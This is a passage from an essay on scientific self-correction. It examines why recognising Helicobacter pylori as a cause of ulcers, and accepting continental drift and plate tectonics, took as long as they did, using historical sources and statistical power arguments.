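Šešelja and Straßer argue that the bacterial hypothesis deserved more work in the 1950s. They consider whether its supporters could have answered the objections to it and had promising experiments to try, and do not claim that it had better support than the acid theory. Supporters could have answered Palmer with silver staining, which researchers already used routinely to find the spiral bacterium that causes syphilis. In the late 1950s, Charles Lieber and a colleague provided a promising lead when they found that antibiotics largely stopped the stomach from turning urea into ammonia, which suggested that bacteria had been doing it.

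Šešelja and Straßer therefore think that information spread too poorly among ulcer researchers, whereas Zollman had argued that it spread too well. They seem to be right about Palmer's stain. If many people had read both his paper and Freedberg and Barron's, someone would probably have pointed out the problem with the stain.

A trial of antibiotics would also have been fairly cheap. In *H Pylori, Plausibility and Greek Tragedy*, published in Science-Based Medicine, Kimball Atwood tells the story of John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner who decided in 1958 that ulcers were an infection and began treating them with a mixture of antibiotics. He eventually claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 patients, but his notes do not record how each patient fared. In 1967 he proposed that professors at a state hospital give 50 patients his pills and 50 the usual treatment. The authorities refused,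 and the next year a medical disciplinary committee fined him.

By the sample-size formula given earlier, a randomised trial with 50 patients per arm has 80% power to detect a difference of about 25 percentage points. Researchers later found that the one-year ulcer recurrence rate was more than 60 points higher in patients who still had the infection than in patients who had cleared it. The trial Lykoudis wanted would therefore probably have shown a benefit even from a mediocre mixture of antibiotics.

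Atwood thinks Lykoudis was treated unfairly, but he defends the doctors who doubted him. Lykoudis never saw or grew the bacteria he claimed to be killing, and when officials asked him to name them, he offered one known germ after another. Doctors often hear from people with patented cures and grateful patients, and most such cures are worthless. These were good reasons not to prescribe his pills, but they did much less to justify refusing a trial with 100 patients.

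### Warren and Marshall's evidence

Doctors had no easy way to take tissue from a living patient's stomach until flexible endoscopes came into wide use in the 1970s. An endoscope is a tube that carries light along glass fibres, and doctors can pass tiny pincers through it to take a sample. In 1979 Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, noticed spiral bacteria on the inflamed stomach lining in one such sample. He asked for a silver stain, which he had used before to look for syphilis, and saw large numbers of the bacteria. Over the next two years he found them in many more patients, usually ones with the same kind of inflammation, called gastritis. Marshall, a trainee new to gastroenterology, joined him in 1981.

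In 1982, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren studied 100 patients who were due to have an endoscopy anyway. *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard, 1997) describes how separate departments recorded the diagnoses and the laboratory results, and nobody saw the two together until the statistician had everything. All 13 patients with a duodenal ulcer had the bacteria. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005) reports that 80% of those with a stomach ulcer also had them. The bacteria were rare in patients whose ulcers came from anti-inflammatory drugs such as aspirin, which makes sense if those ulcers have a separate cause.

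Many patients without ulcers also had the bacteria, and Marshall and Warren's study could not show whether the bacteria came before the ulcers or settled in tissue that was already damaged. Marshall and Warren acknowledged that the study could not prove cause and effect, although they thought the bacteria probably did cause ulcers.

Marshall and Warren also wanted to grow the bacteria in the laboratory, which would let other researchers study them and find out which drugs killed them. More than thirty attempts failed. Laboratory staff treated the samples like throat swabs and threw them away after two days if nothing unusual had grown. Over the Easter weekend of 1982, the staff were busy with an outbreak elsewhere in the hospital and left a sample in the incubator for five days. On Tuesday 13 April they found small transparent colonies of a new species, now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

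Gastroenterologists were mostly unimpressed. Their Australian society accepted 59 of the 67 summaries it received for its 1983 meeting, but rejected Marshall's. Microbiologists at a Brussels workshop on a related group of bacteria that year were more interested, and looked for the new species in their own patients. One of them, Martin Blaser, thought Marshall was a madman when he heard him speak, but later became a leading researcher on the bacterium. *The Lancet* received the full paper in January 1984 and published it in June, after its editor struggled to find reviewers who agreed that it was important.

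### What Marshall's self-infection proved

Microbiologists often show that a microbe causes a disease by meeting three conditions, called Koch's postulates: they find the microbe regularly in diseased tissue, grow it on its own, and produce the disease by giving it to a healthy host. Marshall and Warren had met the first two. Marshall then tried to infect pigs and failed, so in 1984 he tried to infect himself.

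After a colleague checked that his stomach was healthy, Marshall swallowed about a billion bacteria. He felt well for five days, then developed bad breath, nausea and vomiting. On the tenth day, a sample from his stomach showed severe gastritis and many of the bacteria. He took an antibiotic about two weeks after infecting himself, though accounts differ on whether his symptoms had already gone.

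Marshall's experiment on himself was good evidence that the bacterium can cause gastritis, even though he was the only subject. Other researchers later produced gastritis in piglets by infecting them. But Marshall never developed an ulcer, and most infected people never do. To watch ulcers form, researchers would have had to infect many healthy people and leave them untreated for years, which would have been unethical. They could much more easily justify clearing the infection from people who already had ulcers.

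### The eradication trials

Gastroenterologists already had a treatment that seemed to work. Cimetidine (Tagamet) and ranitidine (Zantac) reduce stomach acid, and Atwood gives a healing rate above 90% with acid treatment, against about 30% on a placebo. But the ulcers usually came back after patients stopped taking the drugs. If bacteria were the cause, killing them should keep the ulcers away.

Marshall, Warren and their colleagues tested this between April 1985 and August 1987 in 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. They randomly assigned each patient to cimetidine or bismuth, a metal that doctors had long used for stomach complaints and that also harms the bacteria. Each patient also received either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. Bismuth with tinidazole worked best by far, clearing the infection in 20 of 27 patients. Tinidazole without bismuth did not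 cure ulcers, because the bacteria quickly became resistant to it.

After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of patients who no longer had detectable bacteria and in 61% of those who still had them. Within 12 months, ulcers came back in 21% of patients without the infection and 84% of those who still had it. After seven years, researchers examined patients again and found an active ulcer in 3% of those without the infection and 20% of those with it.

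These figures compare patients who cleared the infection with those who did not, and patients were not randomly assigned to these two groups. Those who cleared it may have differed in other ways, for example by taking their pills more carefully. Bismuth also turns stools dark, so patients could guess what they were taking. Thagard (1997) notes in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* that critics suggested bismuth might heal ulcers by protecting the stomach lining, whether or not it killed any bacteria.

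Later trials answered most of these doubts. Between 1988 and 1990 David Graham's group in Houston gave patients either ranitidine alone or ranitidine with bismuth and two antibiotics, then followed them for two years. All 47 patients whose ulcers healed on ranitidine alone were still infected, and 95% of them had another ulcer. None of the patients cleared of the infection caught it again. An Austrian trial published in 1993 left out the bismuth. Thagard reports that ulcers came back in 85% of patients on ranitidine alone but only 2% of those who also took two antibiotics, so bismuth could not explain the cures.

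Acid still mattered. In a Dutch trial published in 1995, bismuth and two antibiotics had a cure rate of 83%, and adding a drug to reduce acid raised it to 98%. The established error was to treat acid as the main cause and stop looking for another one. A few people still deny that the bacterium causes ulcers. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder* cites the view that the bacterium only keeps ulcers from healing, but this is hard to reconcile with how rarely ulcers came back once the infection was gone.

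The trials could be small because the effect was large. The sample-size formula gives about six patients per arm for 80% power to detect a difference between relapse rates of 84% and 21%, although it is unreliable for groups that small. Researchers mainly needed time, first to find a combination of drugs that cleared the infection and then to see whether ulcers came back.

Money was still a problem, as it was with beta-blockers, because no company owned most of the drugs. Thagard reports that government funders in the United States and Canada were slow to see the importance of the work, and that many early researchers used money meant for other projects. The trial in Perth did have some commercial support, including from a company that made a bismuth drug.

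### What doctors did after 1994

In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health held a conference to settle whether a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Twenty-two researchers, some of them sceptics, spoke to a panel of 14 people who had not publicly taken a side. On 9 February the panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. It considered the fall in recurrence after antibiotic treatment the strongest evidence that the bacterium helps to cause ulcers.

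Many gastroenterologists had changed their minds before this. *Differences between generalist and specialist physicians regarding Helicobacter pylori* (Fendrick, Hirth and Chernew, 1996) reports a survey of 4,500 American doctors soon after the conference. By April 1994, 99% of the gastroenterologists who replied had prescribed treatment to clear the infection at least once, but about a third of the primary care doctors never had. Only 30% of the doctors replied, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

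Hirth, Fendrick and Chernew (1996) estimated in a companion paper, *Specialist and generalist physicians' adoption of antibiotic therapy to eradicate Helicobacter*, that the typical specialist began about 21 months before the typical generalist. Since more than half of the generalists had started by April 1994, the typical specialist must have started by about July 1992, before the Austrian trial appeared and well before the panel met.

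Most patients were still getting the old treatment, however. *History of Ulcer Diagnosis and Treatment*, a timeline from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that in 1995 about 75% of ulcer patients mainly received acid-reducing drugs and only 5% received antibiotics. Nearly 90% of people with ulcers blamed stress or worry, and about as many did not know a bacterium could be responsible.

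The 5% figure probably understates how quickly doctors adopted antibiotics. A course of antibiotics lasts a week or two, while many patients took acid-reducing drugs for months or years, so a survey at any one time would find few people on antibiotics. The 1994 survey, by contrast, would count a doctor who had prescribed antibiotics once as a user, even if most of that doctor's patients never got them.

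Doctors also treated many people for ulcer symptoms without checking whether they had an ulcer. *How do clinicians practicing in the U.S. manage Helicobacter pylori-related gastrointestinal diseases* (1998) reports a 1996 survey of 5,994 doctors, of whom 52% replied. If a patient had a confirmed ulcer and H. pylori, 88% to 100% would treat the infection, depending on the doctor's specialty and whether the patient had had an ulcer before. But among doctors who treated symptoms without tests, more than 95% would start by reducing acid.

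Some doctors who used antibiotics chose poor combinations. In the same survey, 18% of primary care doctors and 5% of gastroenterologists named as their first choice a treatment that the researchers judged ineffective. Relias Media's *H pylori and Dyspepsia* summarises a review of surveys up to the end of 2000, which found that doctors generally knew what caused ulcers, but some still left the infection untreated or used drugs that did not clear it.

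### Why specialists first refused and then agreed

Thagard explains the change through explanatory coherence, the idea that people accept the set of beliefs that fits together best. Two beliefs support each other if one explains the other, and they conflict if they contradict each other or are competing explanations of the same fact. Observations carry extra weight, but people can dismiss one as a mistake if it fits badly with everything else they believe.

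In 1983 most gastroenterologists believed that too much acid caused ulcers, which explained why acid-reducing drugs healed them. Most also believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. The bacterial theory conflicted with both beliefs, and contaminated samples could have explained the few observations that supported it.

By 1995 microbiologists had shown that the bacterium burrows under the stomach's mucus and makes ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it. More than half a dozen studies had shown that clearing the infection cured ulcers. A gastroenterologist who still rejected the theory could not have explained most of these results.

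Thagard also ran simplified versions of both sets of beliefs through a computer model, which rejected the bacterial theory for 1983 and accepted it for 1995. This adds little evidence, because he chose the beliefs and the links between them after he knew the outcome. The explanation is still plausible, partly because it accounts for who changed their minds first. Marshall was new to gastroenterology and had fewer beliefs to give up, and the microbiologists in Brussels had not spent their careers treating acid. Warren had seen the bacteria so often that he could rule out contamination.

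### Whether ten years was too slow

Many people blame the delay on stubborn doctors. Van Der Weyden and colleagues write of the "inevitable resistance of the medical establishment", and *Delayed Gratification* is an essay about why everybody took so long to accept the bacterial cause. Thagard and Atwood are more sympathetic to the doctors. Thagard describes the evidence in the mid-1980s as meagre and reports that even gastroenterologists who found the idea interesting were annoyed that it was promoted so hard before anyone had done the necessary experiments.

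The dates mostly support the sympathetic view. The first eradication trial began ten months after *The Lancet* published the 100-patient study. American surgeons, by comparison, took more than twenty years to begin a trial of radical mastectomy after the first serious evidence against it. Some sceptics also helped settle the question. David Forman, a cancer researcher, thought Marshall's claims about stomach disease were crazy and set out to disprove them, but his own work convinced him that the infection was a major cause of stomach cancer as well as ulcers.

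Before the first trial reported in 1988, doctors had little reason to abandon drugs that healed most ulcers. There is a stronger case for criticising specialists in the years after that, when several trials agreed and the main doubt was about bismuth, but the typical specialist in the survey had started using antibiotics by 1992. The slowest stage was the last, when general practitioners and their patients learned about a treatment that specialists had already accepted and that no company had much reason to advertise.

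The correction therefore took about ten years, counting from the 1984 paper to the 1994 panel. Counting from Freedberg and Barron's study would make it more than fifty, but that study was too weak to be serious evidence against the acid theory. Counting from 1984 leaves out the decades in which the error survived because hardly anyone was looking for evidence against it.

Atwood argues that the discovery could not have come much sooner, because doctors needed modern endoscopes to collect samples and microbiologists needed better methods for growing delicate bacteria. This is convincing for culturing the bacteria, but other tests did not require those tools. Surgeons had been removing pieces of ulcerated stomachs for decades, and anyone could have examined them with a silver stain. Lykoudis's trial would have needed only two groups of patients and a supply of antibiotics.

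## Continental drift, 1912 to the late 1960s

Geologists had no test of whether continents move that was as cheap as the ulcer trial Lykoudis proposed. Continents move by a few centimetres a year, and until the 1980s nobody could measure distances across an ocean precisely enough to detect this. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. Most geologists believed that continents stay in place, and changed their minds only in the second half of the 1960s because of magnetic surveys of the sea floor.

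### Wegener's evidence and the objections to it

Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, traces the idea of continental drift to the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius, who wrote in 1596 that earthquakes and floods had torn America away from Europe and Africa. Wegener was the first to build a detailed case for it that other scientists felt they had to answer.

Wegener (1922), in *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane*, points out that the sharp bend in Brazil's coast matches one in Africa's at Cameroon, and that further south each bulge on one side faces a bay of the same size on the other. He had noticed this in 1910 but thought drift unlikely. He began to take the idea seriously the next year, when he came across a summary of fossil evidence that animals had once crossed by land between Brazil and Africa. He then found mountain belts that seemed to break off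 at one coast and continue on the other. On a modern map, traces of an ice age about 280 million years ago are scattered over almost half the Earth, including some of its hottest deserts, but on Wegener's map they cluster around the South Pole. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* reports that this evidence impressed even his critics.

Other scientists explained the shared fossils by proposing land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Wegener answered that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on the denser material beneath, a balance that geologists call isostasy. A land bridge of light continental rock could not sink, just as an iceberg cannot. So if animals had once walked from Brazil to Africa, the two must have been closer together.

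Critics replied that similar rocks can form in different places, and that among so many formations a few would match across an ocean by chance. They also thought Wegener had misidentified some rocks, including some of the supposed glacial deposits. In 1933 two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, replaced the wide land bridges with narrow ones, similar to Panama, that had supposedly risen and sunk as needed. There was no evidence for these bridges except the fossils they were meant to explain, but many American geologists accepted them.

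The fit of the coastlines was also less exact than it looked. The geologist Wegmann (1948) reports in *Geological Tests of the Hypothesis of Continental Drift in the Arctic Regions* that part of the shelf around Britain consists of nearly 3,000 metres of younger sediment, so its present edge is not where a continent broke. Supporters of drift disagreed about how the landmasses fitted together, and their reconstructions put the same Greenland fjord in places nearly 1,300 km apart.

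Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation and the pull of the Sun and Moon moved the continents, but he realised that these forces were inadequate. The British geologist Arthur Holmes soon proposed a mechanism close to the modern one. He argued that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust, which rise under mid-ocean ridges, sink at deep trenches and carry the continents along. The historian Naomi Oreskes therefore argues in *Continental Drift* that many accounts are wrong to say geologists rejected drift for lack of a mechanism. Geologists read Holmes's papers widely, but few Americans changed their minds. But Holmes could not show that the currents existed, so a sceptic could still reasonably say that nobody knew what moved the continents.

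### The longitude test in Greenland

Wegener thought the great advantage of his theory over its rivals was that astronomers could test it directly. If continents had drifted for millions of years, they were presumably still drifting, and repeated measurements of their positions would reveal it. He predicted the speed by dividing the width of each gap between landmasses by the time since he thought it had opened.

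| Gap | Width | Supposed time since separation | Predicted movement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-east Greenland to Bear Island, off Norway | 1,070 km | 50,000 to 100,000 years | 11 to 21 m |
| Southern tip of Greenland to Scotland | 1,780 km | 50,000 to 100,000 years | 18 to 36 m |
| Madagascar to Africa | 890 km | 100,000 years | 9 m |
| India to southern Africa | 5,550 km | 15 million years | 0.4 m |
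| Brazil to Cameroon | 4,880 km | 20 million years | 0.2 m |

Greenland was the obvious place to look for movement, because Wegener believed it had separated from Europe only during the last ice ages and explorers had already measured its longitude. He dated the separation partly from the rubble left at the edges of the ice sheets, which seemed to join up across the Atlantic. Edward Sabine measured the longitude in 1823 on the island now named after him, and a German expedition did so in 1870. In 1907 J. P. Koch took measurements further north, on a Danish expedition that included Wegener, and used a chain of surveyed triangles to link his site to Sabine's island. Koch compared the results and found that Greenland had apparently moved 420 metres west between 1823 and 1870, and another 1,190 metres by 1907. These distances equal 9 metres a year in the first period and 32 in the second, about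 what Wegener expected.

All three expeditions had used the Moon to find their longitude. Longitude is the difference between local time, which an observer can get from the stars, and the time at a reference point such as Greenwich. An explorer without radio could work out Greenwich time from the Moon's position among the stars, because astronomers had published tables of its position for each hour. But the Moon moves slowly against the stars, so a tiny error in its position causes a large error in the time. At Sabine Island's latitude, an error of one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) in the Moon's position shifts the calculated longitude by more than 200 metres.

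Koch estimated typical errors of 124 metres for each of the two older measurements and 256 metres for his own. He argued that the true error would have to be four or five times the estimate to account for the apparent shift of 1,190 metres, which he thought absurd. But he based his estimates on how well the observations in each series agreed with one another, which would not reveal an error that affected the whole series in the same way. Koch himself wrote in 1917 that the work suffered from "very serious uncertainty", and F. Burmeister objected in 1921 that the true error could be as large as the whole apparent shift. Wegener conceded Burmeister's point in theory, though he thought Burmeister went too far, and called for new measurements by radio.

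Observers in Greenland no longer needed the Moon to find the exact time, because they could now receive it from Europe by radio. Two Danish observers, Jensen in 1922 and Gabel-Jørgensen in 1927, measured the longitude of the same spot at Qôrnoq in west Greenland. Their results differed by 0.9 seconds of time, or about 180 metres in five years, again in the direction Wegener expected. By 1929 he regarded the drift of Greenland as proved.

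The geologist Salomon-Calvi (1931), in *Epeirophorese*, also believed in drift but did not feel competent to judge the errors, so he asked astronomers and geodesists, who measure the shape of the Earth. One of them, Kohlschütter of Potsdam, thought that Greenland had very probably moved but saw a possible flaw in the measurements. Observers differ in how quickly they note a star crossing the wire in a telescope, usually by 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, though two famous astronomers had once differed by a full second. Gabel-Jørgensen had used a device that largely removes this difference and Jensen had not, and apparently nobody had tested the two men side by side. Another geodesist, Livländer, wrote that repeating the measurements once after a few years would settle the matter. Salomon-Calvi expected the answer by 1932 and could not understand why opponents of drift were so heated when everyone would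 soon know.

Wegener died in Greenland in 1930, before he could repeat the measurement himself. In 1932 the Norwegian Hans Jelstrup measured Sabine Island's longitude by radio. The Manchester Guardian's *Wegener Theory* (1934) reports that he found an apparent shift of 615 metres since 1870 and, after allowing for errors, judged 250 metres of it to be real. This conflicted with Koch's figure, although the newspaper presented it as valuable confirmation. If both results were right, Greenland would have moved 1,190 metres west by 1907 and then more than 500 metres back. Koch's measurement was probably wrong by hundreds of metres, as Burmeister had suspected.

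The repeat measurement that Livländer wanted was made at Qôrnoq in 1936, on the same pillar Gabel-Jørgensen had used and with a first-class instrument. *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland* (1939) quotes Nørlund, the director of the Danish survey, who said the result was practically the same as in 1927. At Wegener's rate of 20 metres a year, the pillar should have moved 180 metres since 1927. Nørlund concluded that the earlier shifts were most likely errors of observation.

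### How long the instruments would have needed

The North Atlantic is in fact widening by about 2 centimetres a year, roughly a thousandth of the speed that Wegener claimed for Greenland. For a shift between two measurements to be significant at the usual 5% level, the time between them must be at least

T = 1.96 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²) ÷ v

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors of the two measurements and v is the speed. With the Moon, and errors of 124 metres each time, the shift must reach about 344 metres. At 20 metres a year that takes 17 years. At 2 centimetres a year it takes 17,000.

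Radio measurements were far more accurate, but still not nearly accurate enough to detect the drift. The stated error of the 1927 measurement was 0.008 seconds, or about 1.6 metres at Qôrnoq. Two measurements that accurate could reveal a shift of 4.4 metres, which takes about 220 years. Kohlschütter thought that seasonal and other disturbances could add up to 0.1 seconds in the worst case, or 20 metres, a distance Greenland takes a thousand years to move.

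The pillar at Qôrnoq moved about 18 centimetres in the nine years between the two good measurements. The test had hardly more than 5% power to detect so small a shift, but it was an excellent test of Wegener's speed and ruled it out. That speed was the theory's clearest prediction. It was wrong mainly because Wegener had misdated the separation. At 2 centimetres a year, the gap between Greenland and Bear Island would have taken more than 50 million years to open, not 50,000 to 100,000.

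Measurements of the distance between Europe and America did not help either. Livländer found a yearly change of 21 centimetres, with an error of 28 centimetres, in the direction opposite to the one drift predicted. In 1942 the director of the Paris observatory reviewed twenty years of radio time signals from around the world and found no notable steady movement between the two continents.

Geodesists measured the widening of the Atlantic in the mid-1980s. They recorded radio waves from distant galaxies at telescopes in Europe and North America, and calculated the distance between the telescopes from tiny differences in arrival time. By then nearly all geologists had accepted drift for other reasons, just as astronomers had accepted the Earth's motion before they could detect it directly.

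### Rock magnetism in the 1950s

Wegmann observed in 1948 that most of the evidence for or against drift lay under water, where nobody could yet study it in detail, and that people therefore answered the question according to temperament. The first new evidence came from rocks on land.

When lava cools, iron minerals in it become magnetised in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. The field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles. Averaged over thousands of years, it resembles the field of a bar magnet along the Earth's axis, for which

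tan I = 2 tan λ

where I is the angle at which the field dips below the horizontal and λ is the latitude. Lava whose magnetism dips at 49° therefore cooled at about 30° from the equator. If that lava is now at 50°, either the continent has moved or the pole has.

In the 1950s, British groups led by Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn found many such mismatches. At first geophysicists preferred to explain them by supposing that the pole had wandered. They could test this by comparing continents, because rocks of the same age on two fixed continents should point to the same pole. Rocks from Europe and North America pointed to different poles, but the difference disappeared if the two continents were assumed to have once been joined. This persuaded Runcorn that continents had drifted, and by the late 1950s evidence from India and Australia also favoured moving continents.

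Few others followed him. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* cites two reasons that historians have given. Most geologists didn't know enough about rock magnetism to appreciate the result, and specialists disagreed among themselves, so outsiders waited. Waiting was sensible up to a point, because rocks can lose their original magnetism and acquire a new one later. But the method measured ancient latitudes, so it tested drift much more directly than matching fossils did, and it needed no ships. In his four-volume history *The Continental Drift Controversy* (2012), the philosopher Henry Frankel titled the volume on this period *Paleomagnetism and Confirmation of Drift*. If drift was already confirmed then, part of the remaining delay was a failure to accept a good result.

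### How magnetic stripes tested spreading

In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess, inspired partly by the work on rock magnetism, revived Holmes's currents in a new form. He proposed that hot rock rises at the mid-ocean ridges, forms new sea floor and pushes the older floor away on both sides. The old floor eventually sinks back into the Earth at the trenches. Continents ride along with the moving floor, whereas critics had understood Wegener to mean that they ploughed through it. Robert Dietz named the process sea-floor spreading.

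A second discovery, that the Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, made this testable. During the reversed periods, a compass needle would have pointed south. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge, and Lawrence Morley in Canada, independently realized that if Hess was right, the sea floor should carry stripes of normal and reversed magnetism parallel to the ridge. Lava that cools at a ridge records the field of its time, then moves away as new lava takes its place. Vine and Matthews published the idea in 1963.

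The distance of each boundary from the ridge should equal the speed of spreading multiplied by the time since that reversal. The last reversal was about 780,000 years ago. In the North Atlantic, where each side moves about 1 centimetre a year, its boundary should lie about 8 km from the ridge. In the fastest-spreading parts of the Pacific, it should lie several times further away. A ship towing a magnetometer can easily detect stripes that wide. Geodesists would have had to wait centuries for Greenland to move far enough, but the rock at the ridges already held a record of millions of years of movement.

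The idea attracted little support at first because few good magnetic surveys crossed a ridge and scientists had dated only a few reversals. In 1965 Vine and the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson found the expected pattern on a ridge off the coast of British Columbia and Washington State. The match was imperfect until 1966, when researchers studying lava on land found another short reversal that explained a puzzling stripe. The same year, scientists at Columbia University's Lamont observatory published a profile that the research ship *Eltanin* had recorded across a ridge in the South Pacific. The profile matched its mirror image almost peak for peak.

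The match between the stripes and the dated reversals was hard to explain away. Stripes alone might have had another cause, but it was harder to find one for stripes that were mirror images across a ridge. Researchers who were not studying the sea floor had dated the reversals from lava on land. Only the spreading rate could be adjusted for each ridge. Once it was set to fit one reversal, all the others had to line up too, and they did in one ocean after another. Sceptical oceanographers could also check the pattern in data that their own ships had already collected, so testing the idea again cost them almost nothing.

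In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker in California, and Jason Morgan at Princeton, described the movements as those of rigid plates turning on a sphere, which became the theory of plate tectonics. Drilling then provided a separate check. According to EGU's *Plate Tectonics and Ocean Drilling*, the ship *Glomar Challenger* set out in 1968 and by its third leg had drilled 17 holes at ten sites along the Atlantic ridge. The sediment on the ocean floor was young near the ridge and steadily older away from it, as expected if the floor is moving outwards.

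### When geologists changed their minds

The physicist James Trefil writes that scientists switched to the new theory in less than five years. That seems about right for people who studied the sea floor, but geologists as a whole took longer. Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* reports that in April 1967 geologists were still split between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who did not yet consider it proof.

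Pellegrini reports a survey of American geologists, published by Nitecki and colleagues in 1978, in which 22% had accepted drift before 1961 and about 87% by 1977. The first figure presumably relies on memory, and people may recall accepting a successful theory earlier than they did. The change was too large for new recruits alone to account for it in sixteen years, so many working geologists must have changed their minds.

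Pellegrini doubts that the evidence changed their minds. He sees a much older conflict between people inclined to think of the Earth as fixed and people inclined to think of it as changing, and argues that the second group won partly by gaining university posts. In the survey, recent converts knew no more of the new literature than firm opponents did. Some distinguished scientists never accepted drift. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys complained in 1969 of "biased propaganda" for drift, and in 1972 Paul Wesson published a list of 74 objections.

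But the same survey found that those who knew the modern evidence well had accepted the theory before 1970. The simplest explanation is that the evidence persuaded the people who followed it and others later took their word for it. Most doctors treating ulcer patients had probably not read the eradication trials either.

How quickly geologists accepted plate tectonics also depended on what they studied. Helmut Weissert, a student in Zurich in the late 1960s, told EGU that his university had no course on the theory. His professor of Alpine geology thought it was interesting but did not work for the Alps. The younger staff were already becoming convinced.

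### Why geologists did not accept drift sooner

Trefil thinks that scientists in the 1930s and 1940s were "quite right" to reject drift, because the data were too weak. One of his examples is Greenland, where he says the measurement errors were larger than the claimed movement. The errors Koch published were not that large, but the real ones probably were. Trefil's view fits the later history well, because geologists changed their minds when much better data arrived. It explains less well why some of them were so hostile, or why opinion varied so much from country to country.

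Frankel attributes the stalemate to how the two sides argued. Each could solve some of the problems, such as the shared fossils or the ancient ice age, and each could find difficulties in the other's solutions. As long as every solution had known difficulties, a geologist could reasonably keep the view that worked best in his own region or specialty. On this account, most specialists changed sides in 1966, when the magnetic profiles gave supporters of drift a solution that nobody had a good objection to.

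Frankel describes a favourable reception for drift in South Africa, India and South America, where geologists worked on the matching rocks and glacial deposits, and a mixed one in Britain and Ireland. Opinion in North America was mostly hostile. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* points out that few North American geologists worked on the Southern Hemisphere, so drift addressed problems they were not studying. Two North American geologists, William Long and Warren Hamilton, came to support drift after seeing the rocks in Antarctica. But most geologists in Australia, who also lived near the evidence, opposed drift until the mid-1960s.

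In print, Wegener's hypothesis found little more support in Germany than in America. Demhardt (2006), in *Alfred Wegener's Hypothesis on Continental Drift and Its Discussion*, examined a leading German geographical journal from 1912 to 1942 and found that all but one of the papers supporting Wegener came from his own family. Wegener still had a place in German academia. NASA Earth Observatory reports that hostility kept him from a professorship at any German university, but the title page of his 1922 book lists him as an associate professor in Hamburg.

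Oreskes explains the American reaction differently. She thinks the evidence was good enough, but drift conflicted with how American geologists believed science should work. They had learned to keep several hypotheses in play and let observations decide among them, so announcing one grand theory and then collecting support for it looked unscientific. They also interpreted the past by assuming it resembled the present, but in Wegener's theory the present arrangement of continents and climates was just one of many.

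Her third reason is more technical and concerns how mountains float. In one account, the crust is thicker under mountains, like the hidden part of an iceberg. In the other, the crust reaches the same depth everywhere but is less dense under mountains. American geodesists had used the second account to predict gravity across the United States very accurately. Drifting continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which contradicted that account, and Americans chose to reject drift rather than the account.

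These commitments probably made Americans harder to persuade, but the evidence may not have been sufficient even without them. In the 1930s a geologist with no such commitments would still have found disputed fossils, inconsistent reconstructions and a failed prediction about Greenland. Oreskes herself says the commitments had weakened by the 1960s, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in opinion came from that and how much from the new data.

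Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber argued in 2012 that drift was worth pursuing in Wegener's time, though not yet worth accepting. Šešelja's work on the ulcer bacteria made a similar argument. Their judgement of drift seems the fairest. Geologists had good reason to remain unconvinced, but not to treat the idea as unworthy of research. Reginald Daly of Harvard urged his American colleagues to take up the question in the 1920s, but few did. Surgeons who opposed a trial of radical mastectomy made the same mistake. It probably did less harm in geology, because nobody in the 1920s could have run the test that eventually settled the matter.

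### Navy money and naval secrecy

No university could easily have paid for years of surveys across the oceans. From the Second World War onwards, the US Office of Naval Research paid for much American work on the sea floor, because the Navy needed to hide its own submarines and detect those of other countries. In 1963 Vine and Matthews used data that Matthews had collected from a British naval ship over a ridge in the Indian Ocean. Some of the money was civilian. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey ran the voyage that first mapped magnetic stripes off the American west coast. The voyage was meant to measure depths, but the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California added a magnetometer and paid for it from its director's discretionary budget. The US National Science Foundation supported the *Eltanin*'s research.

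Oreskes has more recently argued that the Navy delayed plate tectonics, contrary to the usual account that naval money made the theory possible. Live Science's *US Navy's Secrecy Likely Stalled Ocean Science Progress for Decades* reports a talk in which she said that postwar secrecy severely limited scientists' access to ocean-floor data. In a lecture in London in May 2025, she argued that the main pieces of the theory were in place in the 1930s and that military secrecy delayed it for three decades.

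Secrecy can make a test harder even after someone has paid for the ship and taken the measurements, because most of the people who could interpret them can't see them. Bruce Heezen and Marie Tharp made the best-known map of the Atlantic floor, but they had to publish it in 1957 as a drawing of the landscape because the Navy had classified detailed depth charts. Outsiders may not even know what to ask for, whereas the reviewers who wanted the Tamiflu trials at least knew that the trials existed.

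Thirty years is much too long, however. In the 1930s no ship could have mapped the magnetic stripes, because suitable magnetometers came out of wartime work on detecting submarines. Depth soundings were also too sparse. Even the 1957 map, drawn with far more data, showed the valley along the middle of the Atlantic ridge but not the pattern of fractures across it. The Japanese seismologist Kiyoo Wadati had found before the war that deep earthquakes lie along sloping zones beneath the trenches, but there were too few good seismographs to convince others that this happened everywhere until the 1960s, when the United States built a worldwide network, largely to detect nuclear tests.

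Secrecy may have delayed progress by some years after 1945, when the Navy was collecting depth data that most geologists could not see. But the first results from the west coast survey, which revealed the magnetic stripes, were in print by 1958, and for five years nobody published a convincing explanation of them. Vine, Matthews and Morley needed Hess's idea of seafloor spreading and the evidence that Earth's magnetic field reverses, and then dates for the reversals, which came from lava on land. None of this was secret, and the last important date was not available until 1966.

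## Two comparison cases: mirror symmetry in physics and the human chromosome count

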